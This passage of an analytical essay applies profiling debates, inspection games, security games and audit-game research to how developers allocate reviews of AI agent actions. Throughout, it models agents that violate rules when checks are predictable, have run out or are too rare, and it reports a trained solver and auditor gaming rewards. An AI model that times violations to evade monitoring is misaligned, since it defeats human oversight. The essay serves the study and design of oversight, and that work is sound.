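The worked example supports Margalioth. Each review of an ordinary action prevents 0.03 violations, so the developer should use all 50,000 reviews on ordinary actions. The ordinary class then has 3,000 violations and the suspicious class 2,000. The total of 5,000 is 50 fewer than under even review and 500 fewer than under targeting. More generally, a developer who knows how each class responds can compare every way of dividing the reviews. An even split is one of those ways, so the best division can't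 be worse, and it ties only if every review prevents the same number of violations regardless of class.

But the winning plan reviews none of the actions that the monitor rates as suspicious, and it catches only about 167 violations. It is profiling in the sense that it treats the classes differently, but it is the reverse of what a developer does by sending the actions with the highest suspicion scores to review. Margalioth had already drawn a related distinction with the economist Tomer Blumkin in *Targeting the Majority* (Blumkin and Margalioth, 2006). They point out that a person from a group with more crime on average isn't necessarily a marginal offender, someone whom a slightly higher chance of a search would deter. Checks deter marginal offenders, who may be in the group with the lower crime rate.

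Margalioth's reply therefore refutes the claim that random checking is best in principle, but Harcourt's objection to ordinary profiling still stands. This is because a monitor's suspicion score estimates only how likely an action is to be a violation, and to build Margalioth's profile a developer also needs to know how the agent would have behaved under a different review rate.

### Choosing a plan without knowing the responsiveness

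Harcourt doesn't have the second number either. In a review of *Against Prediction* in the *American Journal of Sociology*, the sociologist Peter Moskos quotes Harcourt's admission that "we have no good idea how the elasticities compare". Moskos finds the claim that profiling increases crime more intriguing as theory than as practice, because many street criminals don't calculate their chances closely enough for a small change in police attention to matter. Moskos adds that a drug wholesaler who loses couriers to profiling will send more, and that most wholesalers cannot easily recruit couriers of another race.

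In *Search Profiling With Partial Knowledge of Deterrence* (2006), the economist Charles Manski considers a planner who wants to minimise the combined social cost of crime and searches but only partly knows how far searches deter crime. The best policy depends on that deterrent effect, so the planner can't identify it. The planner can still rule out any dominated policy, meaning one for which some other policy does at least as well whatever the truth is and better in at least one case. Manski considers two cautious rules for choosing among the rest. Under minimax, the planner picks the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, the planner picks the policy whose largest possible shortfall from the best policy is smallest.

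Both rules work on the agent example. Suppose the developer knows that a = 1 for suspicious actions but knows only that a is between 1 and 7 for ordinary ones. Regret is the number of violations above the lowest total any plan could have achieved.

| Plan | Violations if a = 1 | Violations if a = 7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews on the suspicious class | 5,500 | 5,500 | 750 |
| Half the reviews on each class | 5,875 | 5,125 | 375 |
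| Same review rate for both classes | 6,175 | 4,825 | 675 |
| All reviews on the ordinary class | 6,250 | 4,750 | 750 |

The minimax rule leads to full targeting, because that plan's worst case of 5,500 is lower than any other plan's. Minimax regret leads to an equal split of reviews between the two classes, which gives suspicious actions a 25% chance of review and ordinary actions about 2.8%. Neither rule leads to a uniform review rate. The ranking of the plans depends on the range of possible values. Putting every review on the ordinary class would dominate the other plans if a developer could rule out values below 4, and full targeting would dominate if they could rule out values above 4.

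This is a problem for anyone who thinks ignorance favours random checking. Shalizi concludes that, in every controversial case, Harcourt's argument leaves no reason to believe that profiling helps. That may be right, but the argument also leaves no reason to believe that random searches do better. In the paper on subway searches, Harcourt settles the question by appealing to the rights of the people in the profiled group. If a policy restricts their freedom from discrimination, its supporters should have to show that it works, and they can't. A developer deciding how to divide checks between file transfers and web searches has no comparable reason to favour one plan, so the certain gain in early catches counts in favour of targeting.

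### Putting a lottery into practice

Harcourt would replace prediction with random sampling in police work and would stop using predictions of future danger after conviction. Officers would not rely on their own judgement instead, since Harcourt regards a hunch as a less rigorous form of the same categorising. Random sampling would also reveal a group's natural offending rate, which is the rate when police search at random and which targeted searches can't show. Harcourt distinguishes this from the group's real offending rate, which reflects how the police are currently searching. Only the natural rate allows a fair comparison between groups. In the agent example the natural rates are 1.9% and 0.35%, and a developer who reviewed only suspicious actions could not discover the 0.35%.

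Barnes thinks that full randomisation is impossible and probably wasteful. Someone still has to decide which roads to patrol, how often, and which crimes deserve the most officers. American police also generally need either some suspicion or the driver's consent to search a car, so they couldn't choose cars to search purely at random. Moskos has trouble picturing random selection anywhere except airports and traffic patrol.

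These difficulties are much smaller for AI agents. A developer with good logs has a list of every action and can have a computer pick from it at random, without asking the agent's permission. The developer still has to decide whether to pick individual actions or whole sessions. If every action has a 5% chance of review, a session of ten actions has about a 40% chance of being at least partly reviewed, and a session of 500 is almost certain to be. Picking whole sessions instead would give short and long sessions the same chance of review, and would deter different things.

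Barnes proposes using some randomness to learn how much randomness is worthwhile. On some days, highway police would use a profile to choose which speeding drivers to stop. On other days, they would use a weighted coin to choose, and would ask the drivers they stopped for permission to search. Choosing the days at random would let analysts compare the two methods fairly. Barnes expects the data to show how each group of drivers responds to changes in policing, and argues that a little randomisation is better for this purpose than complete randomisation, because under complete randomisation the police strategy never changes.

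The proposal would measure natural offending rates well, but it may not measure responsiveness. If drivers don't know in the morning whether it is a profiling day, they have no reason to change their behavior from one day to the next, and analysts would only be comparing two ways of searching the same drivers. To see a response, police would have to announce the change or keep each method in place long enough for word to spread. A developer who switches between review plans has the same problem, since agents cannot respond to a switch they have no information about.

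### Objections that concern people

Harcourt's remaining objections would apply even if profiling did reduce crime. He argues in *Against Prediction* that everyone who commits a given crime should face the same chance of getting caught, whatever their race, class or sex. Moskos finds this more persuasive than the economic argument, and asks why two people who commit the same crime should fare differently because of what others like them have done. Harcourt also warns of a ratchet, in which arrests under a profile seem to justify searching the same group even more.

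A further objection is that when a court lengthens a sentence because people with similar records often reoffend, it punishes someone partly for what they may do later. Yoav Sapir, a senior public defender in Israel, supports and extends this objection in *Against Prevention?* (Sapir, 2008). A psychiatrist who calls a prisoner dangerous is often relying on how people with the same diagnosis tend to behave, so replacing a statistical table with an expert does not remove the problem. Sapir thinks the deeper fault is locking people up to prevent crimes they have not committed.

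None of this is a reason to review every kind of agent action equally. File transfers are not owed the same treatment as web searches, and reviewing them more often doesn't stigmatise the harmless ones. Stopping an agent's job takes away nothing that Harcourt wanted to protect, unless AI systems have interests of their own, which is a separate question.

The argument about responsiveness doesn't depend on race or personhood. The later paper *Henry Louis Gates and Racial Profiling* (Harcourt, 2009) treats the racial harm as a warning about statistical discrimination in general, which goes wrong wherever checking changes behaviour. According to Sapir, Harcourt limits the critique to judgements based on differences in offending between groups, so it would not cover a monitor that flags an agent for writing out a plan to copy a customer's database. That limit is sensible as a matter of fairness,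 because the monitor is judging the agent's own conduct. But the problem with deterrence extends beyond that limit, because whatever evidence reviewers follow, actions without it get fewer checks, and violations among them may increase.

Part of the case for even treatment depends on how people feel. Harcourt suggests that profiling could make the authorities look illegitimate, and cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's work on why people who feel respected by the law are more willing to obey it. This has no obvious equivalent for an agent, but it may have one for the agent's users, who can take their work elsewhere if they think a monitor treats them unfairly.

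When a monitor wrongly flags an agent, it mostly harms users and bystanders, though the developer pays for the review. The user may lose time and privacy, and the transcript may also contain messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. In the worked example, reviewers check about 4,900 innocent actions in the suspicious class under an even rate and 49,500 under full targeting. In the ordinary class, the number falls from about 44,800 to none. The total barely changes, but under full targeting all the innocent actions reviewed come from people who asked agents to do work that looks suspicious.

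Those users may have a lot in common. Security researchers ask agents to do things that resemble attacks, and a monitor trained mostly on English may raise more false alarms on work in other languages. If the same people keep getting delayed or having their files opened, a score meant to rank actions has become a profile of people, and Harcourt's fairness objection applies after all. A developer can check for this by comparing false-alarm rates across groups of users, using a random sample of innocent actions from each group.

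## What the inspection game shows about predictable checks

Harcourt's argument depends on how strongly each group responds to checks, which nobody knows. The inspection game, the simplest model of why predictable checks fail, starts instead from what each side stands to gain or lose. Game theorists use it to work out how often an inspector would check, and how often the inspected party would break the rules, if each side chose its best reply to the other.

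### One visit in two months

The inspection game comes from arms control. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies in the early 1960s, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004). The survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

In 1962 Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied a game in which an inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover, and the inspected state can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution. In the smallest case, the inspector can visit in only one of two months. The state gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if the inspector catches it.

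If the inspector tosses a fair coin to choose the month, the state can exploit this by waiting. Half the time the inspector visits in the first month, and the state can then cheat in the second without risk. Otherwise the state knows the visit is still to come and behaves. Waiting therefore gains the state 1/2 on average. The inspector does better to visit in the first month with a probability of only 1/3. The state then gains 1/3 on average whether it cheats at once (2/3 − 1/3) or waits, and no other plan by the inspector holds it to less.

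A developer with a fixed number of reviews per day has the same problem if agents can tell when the reviews have run out. The developer can avoid this by deciding at random whether to review each action, independently of earlier decisions, because agents then can't use past checks to predict the next one.

### Solving a game step by step

Suppose an AI agent can break a rule with each action, and an inspector working for the developer decides whether to check that action. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. The agent gains 1 from an unchecked violation and loses 9 from a checked one. The inspector loses 1 by checking, which always prevents the harm, and loses 50 from an unchecked violation.

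| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | Inspector −1, agent 0 | Inspector −1, agent −9 |
| Inspector does not check | Inspector 0, agent 0 | Inspector −50, agent +1 |

No pair of fixed choices lasts. If the inspector never checks, the agent does best to violate every time. The inspector then does best to check every time, since losing 1 is better than losing 50. The agent then does best to comply, which lets the inspector save money by not checking.

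Checking on a fixed schedule doesn't help either. If the inspector checks every tenth action and the agent can count, the agent complies on the tenth and violates on the other nine. The inspector then loses an average of (1 + 9 × 50)/10 = 45.1 per action.

The game has a solution only if both sides use mixed strategies, meaning that they choose between their options at random with set probabilities. If the inspector checks each action with probability p, the agent's average gain from a violation is

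(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

On average, the agent gains by violating when p is below 10%, loses when p is above 10%, and is indifferent at exactly 10%. If the agent violates with probability q, the inspector loses 1 by checking and an average of 50q by not checking, so the inspector is indifferent when q is 2%.

When the inspector checks 10% of the time and the agent violates 2% of the time, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Each side's rate has to leave the other side indifferent between its options, so the 10% depends only on the agent's payoffs and the 2% only on the inspector's. Drivers in the Maryland model became indifferent to carrying drugs by the same formula.

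Over a million actions, the inspector makes 100,000 checks and catches 2,000 of 20,000 violations. The inspector loses 100,000 to the checks and 900,000 to the 18,000 unchecked violations, an average of 1 per action. Checking every action would lead to the same loss.

Avenhaus applied a version of the game to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium, the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, which was about right for Munich. The fines should also exactly cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost.

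One reason Avenhaus gives is that the checks weren't purely random. Habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked, so their chance of a check was lower than the official rate. The inspectors also took too little account of how much passengers varied in when and how often they travelled.

### The paradox of penalties

If the agent's loss rises from 9 to 99, its average gain from a violation becomes 1 − 100p, so the equilibrium rate of checking falls from 10% to 1%. The violation rate stays at 2% because it depends only on the inspector's payoffs, which haven't changed.

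In this model, a harsher penalty deters the agent only at first. The inspector then finds too few violations to justify the cost of checking and cuts back, which makes violations worthwhile again. A developer who wants fewer violations therefore has to change the inspector's payoffs. For example, halving the cost of a check would halve the violation rate to 1%.

In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) uses the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat rain as a fixed chance because the weather doesn't react to umbrellas, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who do react to drivers. In *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993), the paradox also holds in a model where each side lacks information about the other and in one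 with more options to choose from, though Tsebelis discusses rival models with different conclusions.

A critique of this work, *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), calls the result misleading, partly because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. In the Munich game, for example, the transport company keeps the fines, so a larger fine also makes each check more profitable. In Avenhaus's formulas, doubling the fine halves both the rate of checking and the share of passengers without a ticket. The paradox therefore holds only when the penalty hurts the offender without rewarding the inspector. A developer collects no fine from its own agent, so AI monitoring is closer to Tsebelis's case than to Munich's.

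### An AI solver and its auditor

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same result for two AI models in training. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides which answers to send for a thorough check. The solver gets a reward of r_A, or a lower reward of r_M if an audit finds its answer bad. It also gets a bonus Ω for any bad answer, because ordinary training can reward answers that are persuasive but wrong. The auditor earns r_catch for catching a bad answer, pays r_audit for every audit, and pays a further r_fp if the answer was good. In equilibrium,

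audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

The game above is a special case. With Ω = 1, r_A − r_M = 10, r_catch = 50, r_audit = 1 and r_fp = 0, the audit rate is 10% and 98% of answers are good. The solver's penalty affects only the audit rate. Agarwal and colleagues identify this as the paradox of penalties and do not present the formula as new. When they write that the solver has an incentive to do something, they mean only that training makes the behaviour more likely, so the solver doesn't have to think about rewards.

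They then trained two copies of a small open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, wrote a one-line test to expose a bug or declined to test. With one fixed set of rewards, the auditor declined 99.7% of the time partway through training.

Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become common, which left the auditor with too little reason to keep checking. That fits the theory but is hard to reconcile with another of their results. At the end of the same run, 59.8% of the solver's responses to problems held back from training were still wrong programs, so the auditor still had many bugs to catch. The auditor's rewards may be a better explanation. It earned 1 point for catching a bug and lost 2 for writing an invalid test, so declining to write a test may have been safer.

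The paper mainly recommends changing the rewards as training goes on. A controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, lets both models adapt, measures the results on held-out problems and increasingly favours the sets that work well. With this method, the share of responses that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. In three comparison runs with fixed rewards, that share ended at about 60%.

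The solver achieved this partly by declining more often, and it tended to decline problems it would have gotten wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer those problems, it got 86% of them wrong, compared with 58% across all problems. On a separate set of programming problems, it again gave far fewer wrong answers, but it declined so often that it solved fewer problems than a solver trained with simple fixed rewards. Each method had only one main training run, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

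Agarwal and colleagues also propose random review of answers that the auditor does not flag. The draw would happen after the answer and the auditor's decision were final, and neither model would see it. An error found this way could count against both models, so the auditor couldn't avoid penalties by never flagging anything. They point out that the penalty also has to be large relative to the gain. At the 5% rate that OpenAI uses for unflagged actions, for example, an agent in the inspection game would expect to lose by violating only if the penalty were more than 19 times the gain.

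### What commitment is worth

The equilibrium assumes that the inspector can change the rate of checking at any time. Suppose instead that the inspector commits to a rate in advance and keeps to it even when the checks find little. If the inspector commits to checking 10.1% of actions and the agent knows this, a violation loses the agent 0.01 on average, so the agent always complies.

| Per million actions | Without commitment | Committed to 10.1% |
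|---|---|---|
| Checks | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| Violations | 20,000 | 0 |
| Violations caught | 2,000 | 0 |
| Cost of checks | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost of unchecked violations | 900,000 | 0 |
| Inspector's loss per action | 1 | 0.101 |

The inspector makes almost the same number of checks in both columns. Commitment removes nine-tenths of the loss because the agent can rely on the checks continuing after it starts to comply.

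The mathematician Michael Maschler published this result in 1966 for a version of Dresher's game. As von Stengel describes it, the inspector uses a "roulette wheel", or some other device with a verifiable probability, to decide whether to inspect. Maschler assumed that an indifferent party would comply, but noted that a slightly higher inspection rate makes the assumption unnecessary, which is why the inspector in the example sets the rate a little above 10%.

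The plan is hard to keep to because the committed inspector makes 101,000 checks and finds nothing. A manager who judges the programme by its hit rate will want to cut it, and for any single action the manager is right, because checking an agent that complies wastes money. But if the checking rate falls to 9% and the agent finds out, the agent does best to violate every time, and the inspector loses about 45.6 per action. Von Stengel notes that an inspector who cannot commit would not inspect someone who was behaving legally.

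An inspector who finds no violations can't be sure that deterrence worked. The agent might have followed the rules even without inspections, or the checks might have missed violations. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by the economist David Rahman showing that occasional planted violations can keep a monitor honest. A developer could hide known violations among the actions under review to test whether reviewers catch that kind of violation, but this would not show what the agent would do if the reviews stopped.

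A developer can write the rate of review into software, but can usually change the software just as easily. Giving the job of reviewing to a supervisor with separate rewards can restore commitment, according to research that Agarwal and colleagues cite, though it creates an opportunity for collusion. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study customers who pay AI providers according to the quality of the work, and observe that a promise to inspect with a certain probability can be hard to enforce.

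Saig and colleagues also find that a customer who could make such a promise, and offer unlimited payments, could push the cost of inspection towards zero by inspecting ever more rarely and paying ever more when an inspection went well. They consider this extreme unrealistic, and show that capping the payments restores a sensible solution. Penalties work similarly in the inspection game. If the agent's loss when caught were 9,999, a committed inspector could deter it by checking just over one action in 10,000. So with commitment, a larger penalty does help, because fewer checks are needed for the same compliance.

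Security agencies already use models of this kind, in which a defender commits to a random schedule and the attacker observes its probabilities before choosing a target. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, point to patrol schedules at Los Angeles airport, in the US Coast Guard and among federal air marshals. They report savings of more than $100 million for the US government. That suggests large organisations can plan patrols this way, but it doesn't show how many attacks the schedules deterred.

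### When the game's assumptions fail

The inspector in the example knows exactly what the agent stands to gain and lose. If the gain were actually 2, the agent would be indifferent at a checking rate of 2/11, or about 18%, and a committed rate of 10.1% would deter nothing. Checking too often is a much smaller mistake. A rate of 25% lowers the inspector's payoff by only 0.25 per action and deters any gain below 3, so an inspector who is unsure of the payoffs should choose a higher rate. The sudden jump from no violations to constant violations also depends on having a single agent with one set of payoffs. In a fleet whose agents stood to gain different amounts, violations would fall more gradually as the checking rate rose.

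Kim and colleagues list estimating the payoffs among the main obstacles to using such models for AI oversight. For instance, a developer deciding where to audit training data would need to estimate how much each corrupted example harms the finished model.

The agent also has to know the rate. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who respond to a hidden audit rate based on their belief about it, which may be too low. If the agent in the example thought the rate was 5%, it would violate even though the true rate was 10.1%. The inspector therefore gains by disclosing the rate while keeping each draw secret.

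Real checks make mistakes. Suppose a check catches 80% of violations and wrongly penalises 10% of innocent actions. An agent that complies still risks a penalty, so it has less to gain from complying. In Agarwal and colleagues' version for imperfect audits, the audit rate at which the agent is indifferent between complying and violating becomes 1/(10 × (0.8 − 0.1)), or about 14%.

The opponent may not reason as the game requires. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, people playing the inspector checked less when penalties rose, as the paradox predicts. But those playing the offender responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts, so harsher penalties may deter more than the theory implies. AI models in training adjust gradually, and their behaviour may circle the equilibrium without settling there. This is partly why Agarwal and colleagues judge their models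 by how the models behave in practice.

The game also treats every action as an equally good opportunity to break a rule. In most of its actions, an agent has nothing to gain by breaking a rule, so a developer who can identify the kinds of action where it does has a reason to check those more often.

For AI agents, the most doubtful assumption is that the penalty matters to them. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the penalty is a lower reward in training, which changes the solver whether or not it understands why. But if a developer keeps the monitor's verdicts out of training, the agent has to lose something else when it is caught, such as the chance to finish its task. If it lost nothing, its average gain from a violation would be 1 − p, which is positive at any checking rate below 100%.

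## The case for random checks weighted by risk

Some actions are usually more tempting chances to break a rule than others, but the inspection game treats them all the same. With risk-weighted random checks, reviewers still choose actions at random, but riskier classes of action have a higher chance of review and every class has some chance. On this view, a suspicion score should determine the probability of a review, never whether one happens.

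### Two classes and one penalty

Suppose, as in the single-class game, that an agent loses 9 when a check catches a violation. A monitor puts 100,000 of a million actions in a suspicious class, where an unchecked violation gains the agent 1. Among the other 900,000 the gain is only 0.2, perhaps because those actions touch nothing valuable. If g is the gain and L is the loss, violations stop paying once

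review rate > g / (g + L)

That threshold is 1/10, or 10%, for suspicious actions and 0.2/9.2, or about 2.2%, for ordinary ones. Deterring both classes takes about 10,000 reviews of suspicious actions and 19,600 of ordinary actions, which together cover about 3% of all actions.

Now give the developer capacity for 5%, or 50,000 reviews, and let the agent know the rates.

| | Even rate | All on the suspicious class | Weighted |
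|---|---|---|---|
| Review rate, suspicious class | 5% | 50% | 16.3% |
| Agent's average gain per violation | +0.50 | −4.00 | −0.63 |
| Review rate, ordinary class | 5% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Agent's average gain per violation | −0.26 | +0.20 | −0.14 |
| Violations | 100,000 | 900,000 | 0 |

The even rate is higher than deterrence requires for ordinary actions and half of what it requires for suspicious ones. Full targeting reviews suspicious actions at five times the required rate and leaves the other 90% of actions unchecked. The weighted plan deters misconduct in both classes and uses fewer reviews than are available. As before, the totals would differ less sharply if the agents in the fleet had different gains from misconduct.

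In the earlier example built on Harcourt's argument, each extra review of a class prevented the same number of violations, so the best plan put every review on one class. Here reviews prevent violations only once their rate reaches the threshold, and raising the rate further prevents no more. A developer should therefore raise the review rate for each class to its threshold and then move on to the next class.

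The weights depend on temptation, meaning what the agent could gain compared with what it could lose. A suspicion score instead estimates the chance that an action is a violation. The two often rise together, since agents that hold passwords have more to take, but a developer who uses the scores directly as review probabilities may get the weights wrong.

### Guards who commit first

The patrol schedules at Los Angeles airport come from a security game, which extends the model of the committed inspector to several targets. Games where one side commits first are called Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. An attacker who watches for long enough learns the odds of meeting a guard at each target, but not where the guards will be on a given day.

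Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 4 and 1 to an attacker, who gets nothing from attacking a target while the guard is there. If the guard picks a target by tossing a coin, the attacker goes for the first one and gains 2 on average. If the guard is at the first target 80% of the time, the attacker gains 0.8 on average at either one (4 × 0.2 or 1 × 0.8). No other split does better, because spending more time at one target raises the attacker's average gain at the other.

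A third target worth 0.5 would get no guard, since the attacker already does better elsewhere. The best strategy in a security game can therefore leave some targets unguarded, but this example assumes an attacker who strikes only once. An agent with a million actions could take every unguarded opportunity, so each class in which it has something to gain needs its own rate of review.

The airport's police began using their game in August 2007. Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, describe the software, which schedules checkpoints on the roads into the airport and, since that November, dog patrols in the terminals. It works in three steps:

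1. The police estimate what each side would gain or lose from an attack by each road. The figures depend on the likely damage, the kind of attacker and the traffic, since officers are less likely to spot an attacker on a busy road.
2. The software finds the odds for each combination of checkpoints that would leave the police best off after every kind of attacker has chosen its best reply.
3. It draws a schedule at random using those odds. Officers can override the draw, but ARMOR warns them if they force a combination that should be rare or forbid one that should be common.

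Pita and colleagues suggest that if there are two checkpoints for three roads, and one road is much less important than the others, the checkpoints might go on the two important roads 70% of the time and on each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. The least important road would then have a checkpoint 30% of the time.

The software also allows for uncertainty about who the attacker is, which makes the game Bayesian. The police might think there is a 20% chance of facing a well-financed group and an 80% chance of facing an amateur, each with different aims and abilities. ARMOR's schedule is the best on average over those types. The dog patrols involved four types of attacker and up to 784 possible deployments, and the software solved those games within 80 seconds.

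### What the airport evaluations measured

In the police's own model, three dog teams on ARMOR's weighted schedule did better than six teams that chose terminals with equal odds. On one Friday, the three teams scored 1.37 and the six scored −1.47, in the units of the police's estimated payoffs. The size of that gap is informative, but the fact that ARMOR scored higher is not, because ARMOR computes the best schedule for the same model that produced the scores.

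Laboratory games tested some of the model's assumptions. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes experiments in which paid volunteers tried to steal gold from pirates who guarded it according to different schedules. Some volunteers knew the guards' odds exactly, and others knew nothing about them. ARMOR's schedules did better than schedules with equal odds in every condition. These results are better evidence because real people chose the attacks, though the researchers still set the payoffs and told the volunteers what they were.

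Evidence from the airport itself is limited. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, including one car with 22 guns. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, or how many the previous system would have found. That system rotated a single checkpoint in a fixed order, so an observer could predict the next location. The airport also got a bigger security budget and began running several checkpoints at once, so a comparison of arrests before and after would partly reflect the effect of the extra officers.

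Police managers and outside security experts praised ARMOR, but Taylor and colleagues, two of whom helped build it, acknowledge that no evaluation had effectively measured its cost or how many attacks it deterred. Measuring deterrence directly would require counting attacks that never happened. ARMOR therefore shows that a police force can run a weighted lottery day to day, but not how much safer the lottery makes an airport.

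### The square-root rule

Another argument for weighted odds doesn't depend on deterrence. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) considers a search for one offender in a large population. The searcher knows how likely each person is to be the offender, but keeps no record of who has already passed a check. Extra screening at airports works roughly this way, since officers may search a traveller they cleared last month.

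The blog post *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?* (2012) gives a short derivation. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i is the offender and qᵢ the chance that any one check falls on that person. If person i is the offender, finding them takes 1/qᵢ checks on average, so the expected number of checks is

p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + pₙ/qₙ

The searcher wants to make this sum as small as possible, and the q's must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little checking from one person to another makes no difference, which requires pᵢ/qᵢ² to be the same for everyone. Each person's chance of a check is therefore proportional to the square root of their risk:

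qᵢ = √pᵢ / (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √pₙ)

In Scientific American's *Face Value*, Press says that if anyone uses profiling for security, it should take a weakened form, such as checking someone with nine times the risk only three times as often.

Suppose one person has a probability of 0.36 of being the offender, and 64 others have a probability of 0.01 each.

| Chance of a check | Prime suspect | Each other person | Average checks to find the offender |
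|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.5% | 1.5% | 65 |
| Proportional to risk | 36% | 1% | 65 |
| Proportional to the square root of risk | 8.6% | 1.4% | 49 |

Proportional checking finds the prime suspect quickly if that person is guilty. But there is a 64% chance that the prime suspect is innocent, and the searcher then wastes more than a third of all checks on someone who has already passed. The two effects cancel exactly, so proportional checking is no faster than ignoring the probabilities.

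A searcher who keeps a list of who has passed would do much better. Checking each person once, starting with the prime suspect, finds the offender after about 22 checks on average. In this example, keeping the list helps more than getting the weights right.

Press extends the rule to checks that can miss the offender. If a check of person i recognises an offender with probability sᵢ, the best weight is √(pᵢ/sᵢ). Suppose two classes of action are equally risky, but reviewers notice every violation in one and only a quarter of violations in the other. The class whose violations are harder to notice should then get twice the chance of review, even though each review of it is less likely to find a violation.

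A developer's problem lies between searching with a memory of past checks and searching without one. A clean review of one file transfer does not clear the next, so the developer cannot cross file transfers off a list. But a thousand clean reviews should lower the estimated risk, and Press's rule keeps that estimate fixed. Hoogstrate et al. (2013) set out 16 versions of the problem, which differ in whether the searcher can list the population, always recognises the offender, may check someone twice, and remembers past checks. They assume throughout that the searcher knows the probabilities exactly.

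The statistician Xiao-Li Meng argues in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (2012) that Press minimises the wrong quantity for airports. A bomber who gets through once does not come back for another check, so Meng thinks officers should minimise the chance that the bomber escapes the first one. They do that by always checking the people most likely to be the bomber. In Meng's example, officers can check 220 of 880 passengers. The bomber escapes 75% of the time if they choose with equal odds, 33.75% under the square-root rule, and 15% if they check the 220 likeliest.

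If officers get many chances to find the same person, the best plan moves towards equal odds, because under equal odds nobody can escape for long. But in the example, the best plan is at most about a third as likely to miss the offender as a plan with equal odds, however many rounds there are.

The right criterion for an AI agent depends on the harm. An agent that posts a password online does the damage at once, so reviewers need to catch that particular action, which favours reviewing the actions with the highest scores. A model that habitually fakes test results gives reviewers many chances to notice, so a developer could spread reviews across a wider range of scores.

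Meng also corrects an error in Press's later account of the rule. When officers can check many people at a time, the formula can produce chances above 100%. The corrected solution always checks the riskiest few and applies the square-root rule to everyone else. This undermines part of the view that a score should never decide a review outright. A developer has good reason not to let a low score rule out review, but a high enough score can make review certain. For example, an agent's written plan to copy a customer database should go to a reviewer every time.

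### Choosing the penalty along with the odds

ARMOR's designers treated the attacker's loss when caught as fixed, but an employer can often change what a violator loses. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a hospital that chooses how often to audit each kind of employee access to patient records and how severely to punish violations. Harsh punishment may make employees fearful and less productive even if nobody breaks the rules.

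If the attacker in the two-target example also loses x when caught, attacking a target worth v brings no average gain once that target is guarded with probability v/(v + x). With no penalty, one guard could only hold the attacker's average gain to 0.8. With x = 2, the targets worth 4 and 1 need guarding two-thirds and one-third of the time. These fractions add up to 1, so one guard can cover both targets enough to reduce the average gain from any attack to zero. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the defender has to give up to impose a penalty of 2.

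Choosing the inspection odds and the penalty together is harder than choosing either alone. Standard methods quickly find the best odds for a fixed penalty. If the penalty can also vary, a simple search may stop at a setting that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. Blocki and colleagues give a method that can get as close to the best answer as the defender wants in a manageable time. A follow-up, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), allows separate penalties for different targets and several auditors, each able to examine only some kinds of violation. Developers have much the same problem when their security engineers and privacy staff review different things.

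Blocki and colleagues assume that the employee knows the audit rule, either from watching or because the hospital has published it. They borrow from cryptography the principle that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends the analysis to large numbers of people who may lie to get a benefit. Suppose half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and anyone caught falsely claiming 2 loses 4. If the agency audits a fraction p of claims for 2, a person entitled to 1 gets 2 − 4p on average by lying and 1 by telling the truth. These are equal at an audit rate of 25%, so lying no longer has an advantage. Nobody gains by falsely claiming 1, so the agency doesn't need to audit those claims.

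At exactly 25%, applicants are indifferent, and Das and colleagues assume they then do whatever is worst for the agency. By the paper's figures, the agency gets 0.25 per applicant at that rate and almost 1.88 just above it. The agency should therefore always go slightly over the threshold, as the inspector did by committing to 10.1%.

Das and colleagues also find that an agency gains nothing by waiting to see the week's claims before it sets its audit rates, provided that larger claims do not carry disproportionately larger penalties. This helps a developer who wants to commit to rates in advance. But if the agency in the example can audit no more than a quarter of applicants, everyone may keep claiming 2 whatever it does, and its best option is to spend its whole budget auditing those claims.

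### Crackdowns on arbitrary groups

A developer with too few reviews to deter violations in all ordinary actions can still deter some by concentrating the reviews. Suppose the developer has 10,000 reviews for the 900,000 ordinary actions, and deterrence requires a review rate of about 2.2%. Spread evenly, the reviews cover 1.1% of the actions and deter nothing. If the developer instead announces that an arbitrarily chosen half of the actions will face a 2.2% chance of review and the rest none, the agent complies in the half subject to review. Violations fall from 900,000 to 450,000, even though the two halves are equally risky.

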